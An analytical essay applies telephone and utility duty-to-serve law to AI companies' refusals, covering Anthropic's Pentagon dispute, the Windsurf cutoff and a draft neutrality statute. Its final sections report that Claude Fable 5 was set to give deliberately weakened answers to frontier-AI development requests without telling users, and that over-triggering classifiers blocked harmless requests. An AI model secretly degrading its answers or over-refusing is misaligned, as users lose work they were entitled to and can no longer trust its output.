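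Age limits are easier to defend, because young users may face different risks and can't always make binding contracts. Anthropic has required users of its consumer app to be at least 18, whereas OpenAI has accepted teenagers from 13 with a parent's permission. A duty to serve could allow either limit if the company published it, applied it consistently, and let adults correct an age check that had mistaken them for minors.

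Anthropic's terms also forbid customers to use its services to develop competing products. A common carrier could not refuse a customer for that reason. This matters most for businesses such as Windsurf, a coding company that lost much of its access to Claude in 2025 amid reports that OpenAI would buy the company.

A provider can respond to a rule violation without closing the account. An archived version of Anthropic's policy listed a warning, a change to the safety settings of the user's product, and suspension. Changing the safety settings has no real equivalent in telephone service. It could be a sensible alternative to suspension, since the user keeps most of what they were paying for, but only if the company tells them about the change. Otherwise, they may blame their own prompts for worse answers.

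Anthropic and OpenAI both let suspended users appeal, but the appeal goes to the company that made the decision. A wrongly disconnected electricity customer can go to a commission that can order reconnection. For AI users, the nearest substitute is usually a contract claim, which few people would bring over a $20 subscription. An outside appeal is probably the most useful thing AI regulation could borrow from utility disconnection rules, and a company could still act quickly in an emergency.

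Anthropic has also added a ground that has no precedent in utility law. Since 12 November 2026, it has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research. A telephone company can act against a customer who abuses its staff because the abuse harms them. Anthropic can't point to an established victim, since it says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. To accept the rule, a regulator would have to find that precaution against a possible harm is a reasonable ground for cutting off service. The ban's narrow scope makes it easier to justify. A warning before suspension would also help, because people may not know when they have moved from rudeness to cruelty.

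### Models for vetted organisations only

Developers have released some of their most capable models only to organisations they have vetted. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a plan to deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the company briefed senior officials before making Mythos available externally. Anthropic later extended access to government partners.

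The restriction exists because a model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker as much as a defender. If the people who maintain widely used software get the model first, they have some time to repair the flaws. Nondiscrimination rules apply only to customers who are similarly situated, and the maintainer of an operating system is not in the same position as someone with a new, anonymous account. Vetting customers by risk therefore seems to be a reasonable classification in principle.

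A common carrier's duty to serve can extend to dangerous goods. Chlorine is so toxic that one bad accident could expose a railroad to ruinous claims. In 2009 Union Pacific asked federal regulators to excuse it from quoting prices for some long-distance chlorine shipments, arguing that the buyers had closer suppliers. The regulators refused. Union Pacific could insist on compliance with safety rules, but it couldn't turn down a lawful shipment because it considered the risk too great.

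The comparison suggests that vetting should have published conditions and that anyone who meets them should get access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, is closer to this than Glasswing was, because security professionals can apply by verifying their identity, while Anthropic chose whom to invite. An invitation list may have been the only practical method in the first weeks, when Anthropic was still learning what Mythos could do, but it tends to favour large, well-known firms over small ones that do the same work. One important difference from the railroad is that federal rules already governed how to carry chlorine safely, whereas AI companies have largely had to write their own conditions.

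It is also unclear when a head start should end. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. If restricted access is supposed to last until defenders catch up, it could last for years. A rule might instead require the developer to review the restriction at fixed intervals and explain why it is still needed.

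Vetting can also widen access. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with the government and other suppliers to enable use suited to the agency's mission and expertise. A duty to serve that required identical treatment for everyone could have made that adjustment harder.

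### The dispute with the Department of Defense

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic provide service on the department's terms. The department had used Claude since 2024 and in July 2025 awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the department's prompts.

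The department wanted a term allowing "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. A formal designation followed on 3 March.

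Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts have disagreed about what happened. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the department kept negotiating after the designation, with one official writing "we are very close here". She also set aside the designation under the first statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

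The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had declined in April to pause the other designation, and on 25 September upheld it 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes extensively from the opinions. The majority held that the second statute covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever their motive. It found no retaliation because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the statute as covering deceptive and subversive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being designated.

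The courts also drew different conclusions from Anthropic's control over its models. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company can't alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The appeals majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". By that reasoning, even a well-meant alignment update could presumably count as manipulation if it made a new version refuse something the department needed.

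On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November. The government was expected to appeal against Judge Lin's ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). If both rulings stand, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the wider bans covering civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business will end.

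Congress may settle part of this question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) described a provision in a pending defence bill that would forbid designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

A duty to serve copied from telephone law would probably have helped the department. The statute makes no exception for government customers, and a telephone company can't lease the Army a line on the condition that nobody uses it to plan drone strikes. Anthropic could have replied that a carrier only has to supply what it offers, and that it had never offered Claude for the two prohibited uses. But Kavanaugh's objection to exempting filtered internet service applies here too, because that defense would let the company choose whether to comply.

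Anthropic's better reply would have been about reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and a railroad may refuse a load that its bridge can't bear. He objected to surveillance partly because he was concerned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which is also a reliability problem. But he also argued that existing law had not been written for what AI makes possible, and a carrier can't refuse a lawful customer because it thinks the law is out of date.

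Even so, there is little reason for this duty to protect the state. It is meant for customers with few alternatives and little bargaining power. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and at a single meeting he could threaten both to exclude the company and to compel it to serve. The state also has the Defense Production Act, under which the President can require companies to give priority to defence contracts. A general duty to serve could make that exceptional power routine. Any statute should therefore expressly exempt negotiated government contracts and leave them to procurement law.

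The duty also would not have protected Anthropic from exclusion, since it binds sellers and leaves buyers free to go elsewhere. Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. Anthropic objected to the punishment that came with that choice. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the punishment has cost the company billions of dollars.

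### Grounds for refusal compared

The entries below describe usual US practice. In the last column, "yes" means that at least one leading AI company uses the ground.

| Ground for refusing or cutting off | Telephone company or utility | Bank | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills | Yes, after notice | Yes | Yes |
| Illegal use | Yes, often after official notice | Yes | Yes, on the company's own judgement |
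| Customer is outside the area served | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign ownership alone | No, unless the government orders it | Yes, usually as part of a risk assessment | Yes |
| Age | Yes, for opening an account | Yes, for opening an account alone | Yes |
| Political or religious views | No | The 2025 order opposes it | Not a stated ground |
| Lawful use the company objects to | No | Often, though the 2025 order opposes political reasons | Yes |
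| Customer builds a competing product | No | Possible, but rarely relevant | Yes |
| Failure to pass a risk check | Only under reasonable safety or credit conditions | Yes, and often compulsory | Yes, for some models |
| Cruelty to the product itself | No | No | Yes, at Anthropic |

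## Equal treatment of business customers, including rivals

An AI company can harm a business customer without closing its account, by serving a competitor faster, charging that competitor less or giving it a new model a month earlier. Telephone law addresses this in section 202(a) of the Communications Act (U.S. Code, *Title 47—Telecommunications*), which bars a common carrier from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably in charges, practices, facilities or services "for or in connection with like communication service" and from giving anyone an undue preference.

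### The test for telephone companies

The D.C. Circuit asks three questions about an alleged violation, which it set out in *Competitive Telecommunications Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993):

1. Are the services alike?
2. If so, does the carrier treat the customers differently?
3. If it does, is the difference reasonable?

The customer has to prove that the services are alike and that the carrier treated them differently. The carrier then has to justify the difference, as Lyons explains in *Net Neutrality and Nondiscrimination Norms in Telecommunications* (2012). This helps customers, who rarely know a carrier's costs or motives.

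Two services are alike if customers see them as doing the same job and choose between them only on cost. In the 1993 case, AT&T had negotiated packages with large businesses for less than the separate services would have cost, and its competitors called this discrimination. The court accepted that a package was a different product because the customer gave up control over how AT&T provided the service. For example, a company worried about security could no longer insist on avoiding satellite links. But the court refused to count extras such as network monitoring as a relevant difference, since providing them free amounts to a discount.

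Both points apply to AI. A developer who lets the provider choose which model answers each request gives up control that a developer who names a snapshot keeps, so the provider could charge them different prices. But if a provider gave one legal-software company higher usage limits than its competitor at the same price, it would be giving that company a discount and would have to justify it.

Volume discounts and priority tiers can pass the test. A carrier can charge more for faster service because it counts as a different service. Lyons gives the example of the Postal Service, which charges more for Priority Mail than for first-class mail. A volume discount is a different price for the same service, so the carrier has to defend it as reasonable, usually by showing that large orders cost less to handle. The D.C. Circuit also held that a negotiated deal is lawful if it is open to any customer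 who accepts its terms. AI companies already sell cheaper processing for work that can wait, and they could probably keep doing so. Private contracts with large customers would be harder to police, because each one may have enough special features to count as a different product.

Competition makes the test easier for carriers to pass. In the D.C. Circuit's *Orloff v. Federal Communications Commission* (2003), a Verizon Wireless customer in Cleveland complained that the company gave better deals to people who haggled. Verizon admitted that it had no rule for these deals, and its salespeople offered free minutes or cheaper phones when they needed to close a sale. The court agreed with the FCC that this was reasonable, because five network owners competed in Cleveland and unhappy customers could leave. It distinguished earlier cases about dominant carriers, whose favouritism could decide whether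 a customer's business survived. Verizon still could not refuse to deal with a segment of the public whose business it normally accepted.

Visa and Mastercard impose equal-treatment rules on merchants. Under their traditional "honour all cards" rules, a shop that takes a network's credit cards must take them from every issuing bank, including rewards cards that cost the shop more. The AI equivalent would be OpenAI requiring any coding tool that offers one of its models to offer all of them. That would protect OpenAI's sales and weaken the toolmaker's bargaining position, so the card rules are a poor precedent for a rule meant to protect developers.

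### How Windsurf lost access to Claude

Windsurf makes a coding agent, a tool that writes and edits software on request, and lets users choose among models from many companies. By April 2025, it had annualized revenue of about $100 million. That month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and in early May it reported that the two companies had reached a deal. Less than a month later, according to Ramzanali and Rajan, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose access to several Claude models within five days.

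The notice covered nearly all the capacity that Windsurf bought directly from Anthropic for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf said in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025), issued before Cognition bought the company, that it had always been willing to pay and couldn't find enough capacity elsewhere in the time available. Windsurf withdrew direct access to the models from free users, who could still connect with their own Anthropic keys, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf had already been left without direct access to Claude 4 when it launched in May, although competing tools such as Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it.

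An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, told a TechCrunch conference, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Kaplan gave OpenAI's expected purchase of Windsurf as the main reason for cutting access and limited computing capacity as another.

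OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July, Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology for $2.4 billion, and Cognition, which makes Devin, bought what remained. On 16 July, Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

If section 202(a) had applied, the first two questions would have been easy for Windsurf. It bought access to the same models as Cursor, through the same API and for the same purpose, and it lost that access while Cursor apparently kept it. The outcome would have depended on whether Anthropic's reasons justified the difference.

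A capacity shortage is a good reason to limit sales, but it doesn't explain why Windsurf was the customer that lost almost all of its capacity. Anthropic could have capped every customer's growth or cut everyone by the same percentage. It chose Windsurf because of who might soon own it. Congress wrote the railroad rules largely to stop carriers from favoring some of the businesses that depended on them over others.

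Anthropic would probably have lost to Windsurf. It could have relied on *Orloff* and pointed out that Windsurf had other suppliers. But *Orloff* allowed unequal discounts, and the court said that a carrier still couldn't turn away a type of customer it normally served, which for Anthropic included coding tools. Anthropic's better argument might have been that Windsurf would pass Claude's answers to OpenAI, a possibility that The Decoder raises. But Windsurf was still independent in June, and a contract could have banned such transfers and let Anthropic end the service on the day OpenAI took over.

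The damage seems to have been moderate. Ramzanali and Rajan call a provider's power to cut off customers "an existential risk for startups", and they cite press reports that some frustrated users left. But a Windsurf executive told TechTalks that usage had not dropped significantly (*Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact*, 2025). The executive had reasons to play down losses, but also said that users' most frequent request was to restore Claude. A smaller company that relied only on Claude could have fared much worse.

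### OpenAI, xAI and outside coding tools

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. OpenAI's staff had connected Claude to their internal tools through the API in the weeks before GPT-5 came out. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its ban on using Claude to "build a competing product or service", which covers training competing models. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI defended its use as testing rather than training. OpenAI also called the practice "industry standard" and noted that its own API remained open to Anthropic, according to The American Bazaar.

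OpenAI would have had a weaker case than Windsurf. Anthropic was enforcing a published term against something OpenAI had done, whereas Windsurf lost access because of a purchase that had not happened. Anthropic also said OpenAI could still use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The companies therefore agreed that some testing was acceptable, and a regulator would have had to decide whether OpenAI had gone beyond such testing into product development.

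In January 2026, Anthropic stopped xAI's developers from using Claude through Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan object that Anthropic blocked its customer's customer. This is like a telephone company telling a hotel which guests can use the phones. Anthropic could answer that its usage rules also bind its customers' users, and that xAI builds a competing model.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that by May, SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, was renting computing capacity to Anthropic. SpaceX then took control of Cursor, and Anthropic kept supplying it, according to the market-research firm IDC (2026). OpenAI, however, got into a dispute with Cursor, citing both an earlier breach of contract by Twitter and Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI had trained its Grok model on OpenAI's outputs. Anthropic may have had good reasons for treating the same corporate family differently in January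 and September, but an outside developer would probably conclude that access depends partly on alliances between companies.

Anthropic also blocked outside coding tools such as OpenCode from running on its flat-rate monthly subscriptions in January. API customers pay for each use, so heavy users save money by running their preferred tool on a subscription. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* explains that OpenCode made its requests look as if they came from Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. Anthropic attributed the block to bugs and unusual usage patterns that it couldn't diagnose. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026) reports that OpenAI took the opportunity to work with OpenCode to let people connect their ChatGPT subscriptions.

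A subscription and the API may well be like services under the telephone test, since both give a programmer the same model and many would choose between them on price alone. Anthropic would then have to explain why someone using Claude Code could pay a flat rate while someone using OpenCode could not. Cost might be a good explanation, since automated tools can use far more computing than a person typing questions, but Claude Code is automated too, so Anthropic would need evidence that the outside tools cost more or caused more faults. Disguising the requests would count against OpenCode, though it would have had little reason to disguise them if Anthropic had offered an approved way to connect.

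In May 2026 Anthropic let outside tools back onto its paid plans but gave subscribers a separate monthly credit for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). A credit is much easier to defend than a block because it limits the cost without restricting which tools people may use. It still favours Claude Code, though, if that tool has a more generous allowance.

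### A draft neutrality statute

Ramzanali and Rajan published a draft statute with their January 2026 report. The statute's general rule closely follows section 202(a), banning "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in charges, practices and services. Under the draft, practices include speed, usage limits, reliability, uptime and "version availability". The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator explains that companies could still sell different levels of service but could not discriminate among buyers of the same level.

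Adding version availability matters because a provider that gave a new model to one law-software company in March and to its competitor in June would have to justify the delay. A provider would also have to justify quietly keeping an old model running for one large customer after retiring it for everyone else. Vetted access, as in Project Glasswing, could still comply. But the clause requires only equal availability, so a provider could still withdraw a version from everyone at once.

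Another difference from telephone law could weaken the draft. Section 202(a) compares services, while the draft compares "similarly situated customers". Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not in the same position as Cursor. Under section 202(a), that argument would come up when Anthropic had to justify the difference in treatment, but under the draft it could defeat Windsurf's claim before Anthropic had to justify anything. Ramzanali and Rajan intend their rule to cover Windsurf, and they could make this clear by adding a sentence saying that a customer's ties to a competitor do not by themselves make its situation different.

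A similar gap affects the provider's own products. The general rule applies to "all customers", including companies the provider owns or has invested in, but an in-house product such as Anthropic's Claude Code wouldn't normally be called a customer. Since Ramzanali and Rajan want to stop providers from favouring their own applications, the text should mention in-house products.

The draft then bans five practices outright:

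| Banned practice | Example of what it would stop | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bundling a model with a product it does not need | Making customers take a cloud storage plan to get a model | Also covers optional bundles, such as an office suite with an assistant |
| Favouring affiliates when computing or other resources are scarce | Slowing other legal tools to serve one the provider has invested in | Does not mention customers tied to a competitor |
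| Charging customers for switching or for using several models | An exit fee | A lost volume discount can look like an exit fee |
| Using a customer's private business information to compete with it | Studying a coding tool's requests to copy its features | Hard to detect from outside |
| Making access conditional on any of these practices | Refusing service to a customer who won't accept a bundle | Inherits the problems above |

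None of these bans has an exception for reasonable conduct. That makes the bundling clause stricter than telephone law, since the D.C. Circuit let AT&T sell optional packages. Read literally, the clause could stop Google from including Gemini in its office software even if customers could also buy the two separately. A ban on forcing customers to take the bundle would remove most of the danger.

Some evidence supports the ban on favouring affiliates. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation that found a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for leading chips in order to serve a model developer it had partnered with. They also note that OpenAI's investment fund owns part of Harvey, the legal-technology company, which gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over its competitors. They do not show that OpenAI has done so.

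Providers would have to publish all their prices and discounts, and their policies on refusing service and on service quality. This resembles the old telephone tariff but is less strict. Section 203 of the Communications Act forbids a carrier to charge anything other than its published price and normally requires 120 days' notice of a change, but the draft contains neither rule. Published discounts would help a small developer find out that a competitor pays less. They would also help three large providers watch and match each other's prices, so it might be better for providers to report individual discounts to a regulator in confidence.

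The exceptions appear to contain a drafting error. Under the clause, nothing in the section "shall be construed to require" a provider to do the things listed. This wording works for the first two items, which are giving access to companies controlled by foreign adversaries or on certain federal lists, and obstructing compliance with the law. But paragraph (d)(3) reads "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", and continues with preventing and responding to security incidents. As worded, providers need not protect against malicious activity. Ramzanali and Rajan almost certainly meant that providers may do so, because they call in their report for exceptions covering unlawful activity and misuse that creates fraud or security risks.

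A court might find that a provider acted reasonably under the general rule when it blocked a suspected criminal, but that reasoning would not apply to the five outright bans. A corrected version could provide that nothing in the section *prohibits* reasonable, good-faith steps against such activity. The words "reasonable" and "good-faith" would be essential because, without them, a provider could call any inconvenient competitor a security risk.

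The exception for federal lists is also too broad. It covers any entity the government has identified as a national-security risk, so a company would lose protection if officials listed it for refusing a contract term, as the Department of Defense did with Anthropic. Limiting the exception to lists that legally restrict dealings with the company would reduce that danger.

The definitions are far too broad. A "foundation model" is any component that uses AI and computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs, which includes a spam filter. The statute would cover anyone who offered such a component across state lines, regardless of their size or whether they had an API. *Orloff* suggests that a carrier without market power needs less supervision, so a threshold based on revenue or use would make sense. Ramzanali and Rajan leave enforcement open. Congress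 would need penalties larger than those in section 202, which are $6,000 per offence and $300 a day.

### Competing products and distillation

The draft doesn't mention terms that forbid customers to compete. Anthropic's is broad enough to cover many of its own customers. Cursor competes with Claude Code, so if it builds its product with Claude, it is arguably building "a competing product". Anthropic sells Claude to Cursor, so it evidently doesn't enforce the term that way. But when many customers may be breaking a rule, the provider can easily enforce it against only the ones it chooses. A neutrality statute should allow customers to build competing applications and require the provider to enforce any remaining restriction consistently.

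Distillation is a harder case. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model and trains a second model to produce similar answers. The second model can pick up some of the first one's abilities without its developer repeating all the work. US copyright law probably gives the first model's developer little protection because it covers works by human authors. Companies therefore rely on their contracts.

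vrypan would make distillation a protected right. He argues that a telephone company can charge for calls but can't stop customers from building competing services on its network, and that AI companies should likewise sell computation without controlling the results. Prices would rise in the short term, he admits, because a provider that sold below cost would be subsidising future competitors. He considers this healthy. He also points out that the models themselves learned from centuries of other people's writing.

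The telephone comparison fails here because a competitor that buys enough answers from Claude may be able to train a partial copy of it, while making calls over AT&T's network does not give a competitor a network of its own. Providers also cite security, since the copy may not decline requests that Claude declines, and Claude's safety classifiers do not screen the copy.

Charging market prices would not easily solve the problem either. Suppose that a model cost $1 billion to train and its provider charges $10 per million tokens, the word fragments in which companies measure use. A competitor that buys 10 billion tokens of answers pays $100,000. To recover even a tenth of the training cost from that sale, the provider would have to multiply its price by 1,000, which no ordinary customer would pay. It could charge more for training use alone, but it would then be treating customers differently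 according to what they do with the answers. It would also need some way to tell who was distilling. (The competitor would still have to pay for its own computing and engineers, and the copy might be much worse.)

A ban on training competing models on a provider's outputs therefore seems reasonable if it applies to everyone. It shouldn't cover comparing models or testing their safety, which Anthropic was willing to let OpenAI continue. A provider also shouldn't be able to cut off a coding tool merely because its owner might distil the model. IDC calls distillation a "first-order competitive risk", and companies will be tempted to cite a risk that large when they refuse service for other reasons.

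### Whether a duty to serve rivals would discourage investment

Companies may invest less if they have to share what they build with rivals, and the rivals may rent instead of building anything themselves. Lyons says the FCC's attempt in the late 1990s to create local telephone competition by making established companies open their networks to competitors is widely viewed as a failure. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court raised the same worry about investment when it declined to use antitrust law to make Verizon share its network on better terms.

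The objection is weaker against the Vanderbilt draft than against those telephone rules from the 1990s, under which regulators also set the prices at which competitors could lease the networks. The draft would let a provider set its own prices as long as it didn't discriminate unreasonably, and vrypan notes that telephone companies recovered large investments by charging for access. Anthropic had chosen to sell to Windsurf and was already receiving its price. A duty to keep selling to Windsurf on the terms it offered other customers would have taken away a chance to hurt OpenAI, but not the revenue that pays for new models.

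Founders also have less reason to start a company if they expect to lose access to a model once they succeed. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, a start-up programme, had built their products around AI from the beginning, and that nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Ramzanali and Rajan add that competition among the model companies may not help in time. If the lead changes hands every few months, each leader could still exploit its customers while it is ahead, in what they call a "serial monopoly". Windsurf's steady usage is some evidence against this, because its users had acceptable alternatives to Claude even when Anthropic led in coding.

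A provider gives up the most by serving a rival when computing capacity is scarce. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and had seen closer to eightyfold. During such a shortage, each chip used for a competitor's requests is unavailable to other customers or to Claude Code. A provider should therefore be free to refuse extra capacity to everyone, including rivals. But it should need a better reason to take existing capacity from one customer in five days while leaving that customer's competitors' capacity intact.

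## Equal treatment of lawful uses, and safety limits on answers

A customer can have full access to a service that works badly for one purpose. Carrier law covers this too. A telephone company must serve a union organiser and an employer's lawyer on the same terms, and it may not reduce the quality of their calls because it dislikes the subject. Applied to AI, the rule would stop a provider from giving worse service for some lawful uses than for others. Safety limits on frontier assistants make service worse for some lawful uses, so the rule would need an exception, and it would be hard to decide how wide to make it.

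### Lawful messages on a carrier's network

In the 1980s, businesses sold recorded sexual messages by telephone, known as dial-a-porn. Congress banned both obscene and merely indecent messages in 1988. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on obscene messages because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. It struck down the ban on indecent messages because adults had a right to hear them, and Congress had not shown that milder measures, such as access codes or payment by credit card, would fail to keep children away.

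*Sable* limited what Congress could do, but *Carlin Communications v. Mountain States Telephone and Telegraph* (1987) concerned the telephone company's own choices. An Arizona prosecutor had threatened to charge the company, Mountain Bell, and it disconnected Carlin's messages. The Ninth Circuit held that the threat turned the disconnection into government action and violated Carlin's rights. But it let Mountain Bell keep a policy, which the company had since adopted for itself, of excluding all adult entertainment from its recorded-message network. Telephone companies typically billed the callers on such networks and passed on a share to the message providers, so they were closer to business partners than to a neutral line. An AI company would have an even stronger claim to the freedom to exclude content, because it produces the message as well as selling it.

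The FCC's 2015 net neutrality rules were stricter. They barred internet providers from slowing or degrading lawful traffic because of its content or the application that sent it. They made an exception for reasonable network management, which had to have a mainly technical purpose and be tailored to it. A provider could use this exception to block malicious software, but not to slow a competitor's video service to protect its own. Providers also had to disclose how they managed traffic.

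Comcast had shown in 2007 why disclosure mattered. Customers who shared files with a program called BitTorrent found that their uploads kept failing. Comcast's equipment was breaking the connections by sending each computer forged messages that appeared to come from the other. Comcast at first denied interfering. The FCC ruled in 2008 that the practice was unreasonable, partly because Comcast targeted one application even when the network wasn't busy, and partly because it had hidden what it was doing. A court threw out the order in 2010 because the FCC lacked the legal authority to issue it, without deciding whether Comcast had behaved reasonably.

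A frontier assistant could not follow the rule on lawful traffic as it stands. Asking how an attacker might exploit a software flaw is usually legal, even though the answer could help someone break into a hospital's computers. A telephone company can leave crime to the police because a telephone line adds little to a criminal's skill, but a model's answers may provide the skill a criminal lacks.

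The exception for network management is a reasonable starting point for AI. Under a similar rule, a provider could restrict lawful requests if the restriction mainly served safety, was about as narrow as current detection methods allow, and was disclosed. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 is a good test of such a rule because the company restricted several kinds of lawful request at once and at first hid one of the restrictions.

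### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic said classifiers would look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer them, with a notice to the user each time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, so the switch protects the public without a flat refusal.

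The 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests, described another limit that the launch announcement did not list. It covered help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train a model across many machines or designing specialised chips. According to the original wording, which Willison preserved, Fable 5 would go on answering these requests itself, but Anthropic would make it less effective and would not tell the user. The card named three methods:

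- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors alter the model's internal activity while it works, which pushes it towards or away from a kind of behaviour.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone.

An engineer with a faulty training run might therefore have received a deliberately weakened answer under Fable 5's name and spent days acting on it.

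Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives two reasons for the limit. The company feared that Claude would speed up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks without "commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe that danger was. It also noted that its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and that enforcing them automatically would avoid helping the people most willing to break them. Anthropic presumably hid the limit because people trying to get around a visible block would know when to try different wording.

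Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the loss of access for his work "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the claim that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else.

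Howard's objection would be strong under a rule like the FCC's, which did not accept a business motive as network management. Anthropic's safety reason may well be sincere, but the limit also protected its lead. If the concern was developers with poor safeguards, the company could have offered full access to those who could show good ones, as it does for vetted security professionals. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the system card, is more generous. It holds that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, even if its reasons are partly competitive, and that the only serious mistake was hiding the limit.

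Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That estimate doesn't show that the detector was accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 out of 10 million requests really concern frontier development, and that the detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags one in 5,000 of the others. It will flag 950 requests correctly and about 2,000 by mistake. The flagged requests will make up about 0.03% of traffic, but about two-thirds of them will have been flagged wrongly.

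The risk of mistakes was real because frontier development is hard to define. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that frontier development has no clear border with other AI research, including much work on safety, and that Anthropic's earlier filters had often blocked harmless requests. The limit might therefore have handicapped some people who were trying to make models safer.

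The reported false positives came from the visible safeguards. Anthropic had admitted at launch that these would catch harmless requests, and said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Nobody could compile a similar record for the hidden limit, because users caught by mistake would have seen only a disappointing answer.

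Anthropic reversed course the day after launch. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologised, but warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. By 11 June, Anthropic had revised the system card. In the app, flagged requests about frontier development now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason category, and developers can choose to have an Opus model answer automatically.

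Making the hidden limit visible resolved some objections but not all. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the visible cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and attributes the damage to the hidden limit. The change did not address Howard's complaint, because other developers still could not use Fable 5 for work that Anthropic could do with the same underlying model.

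### What outside evaluators could not measure

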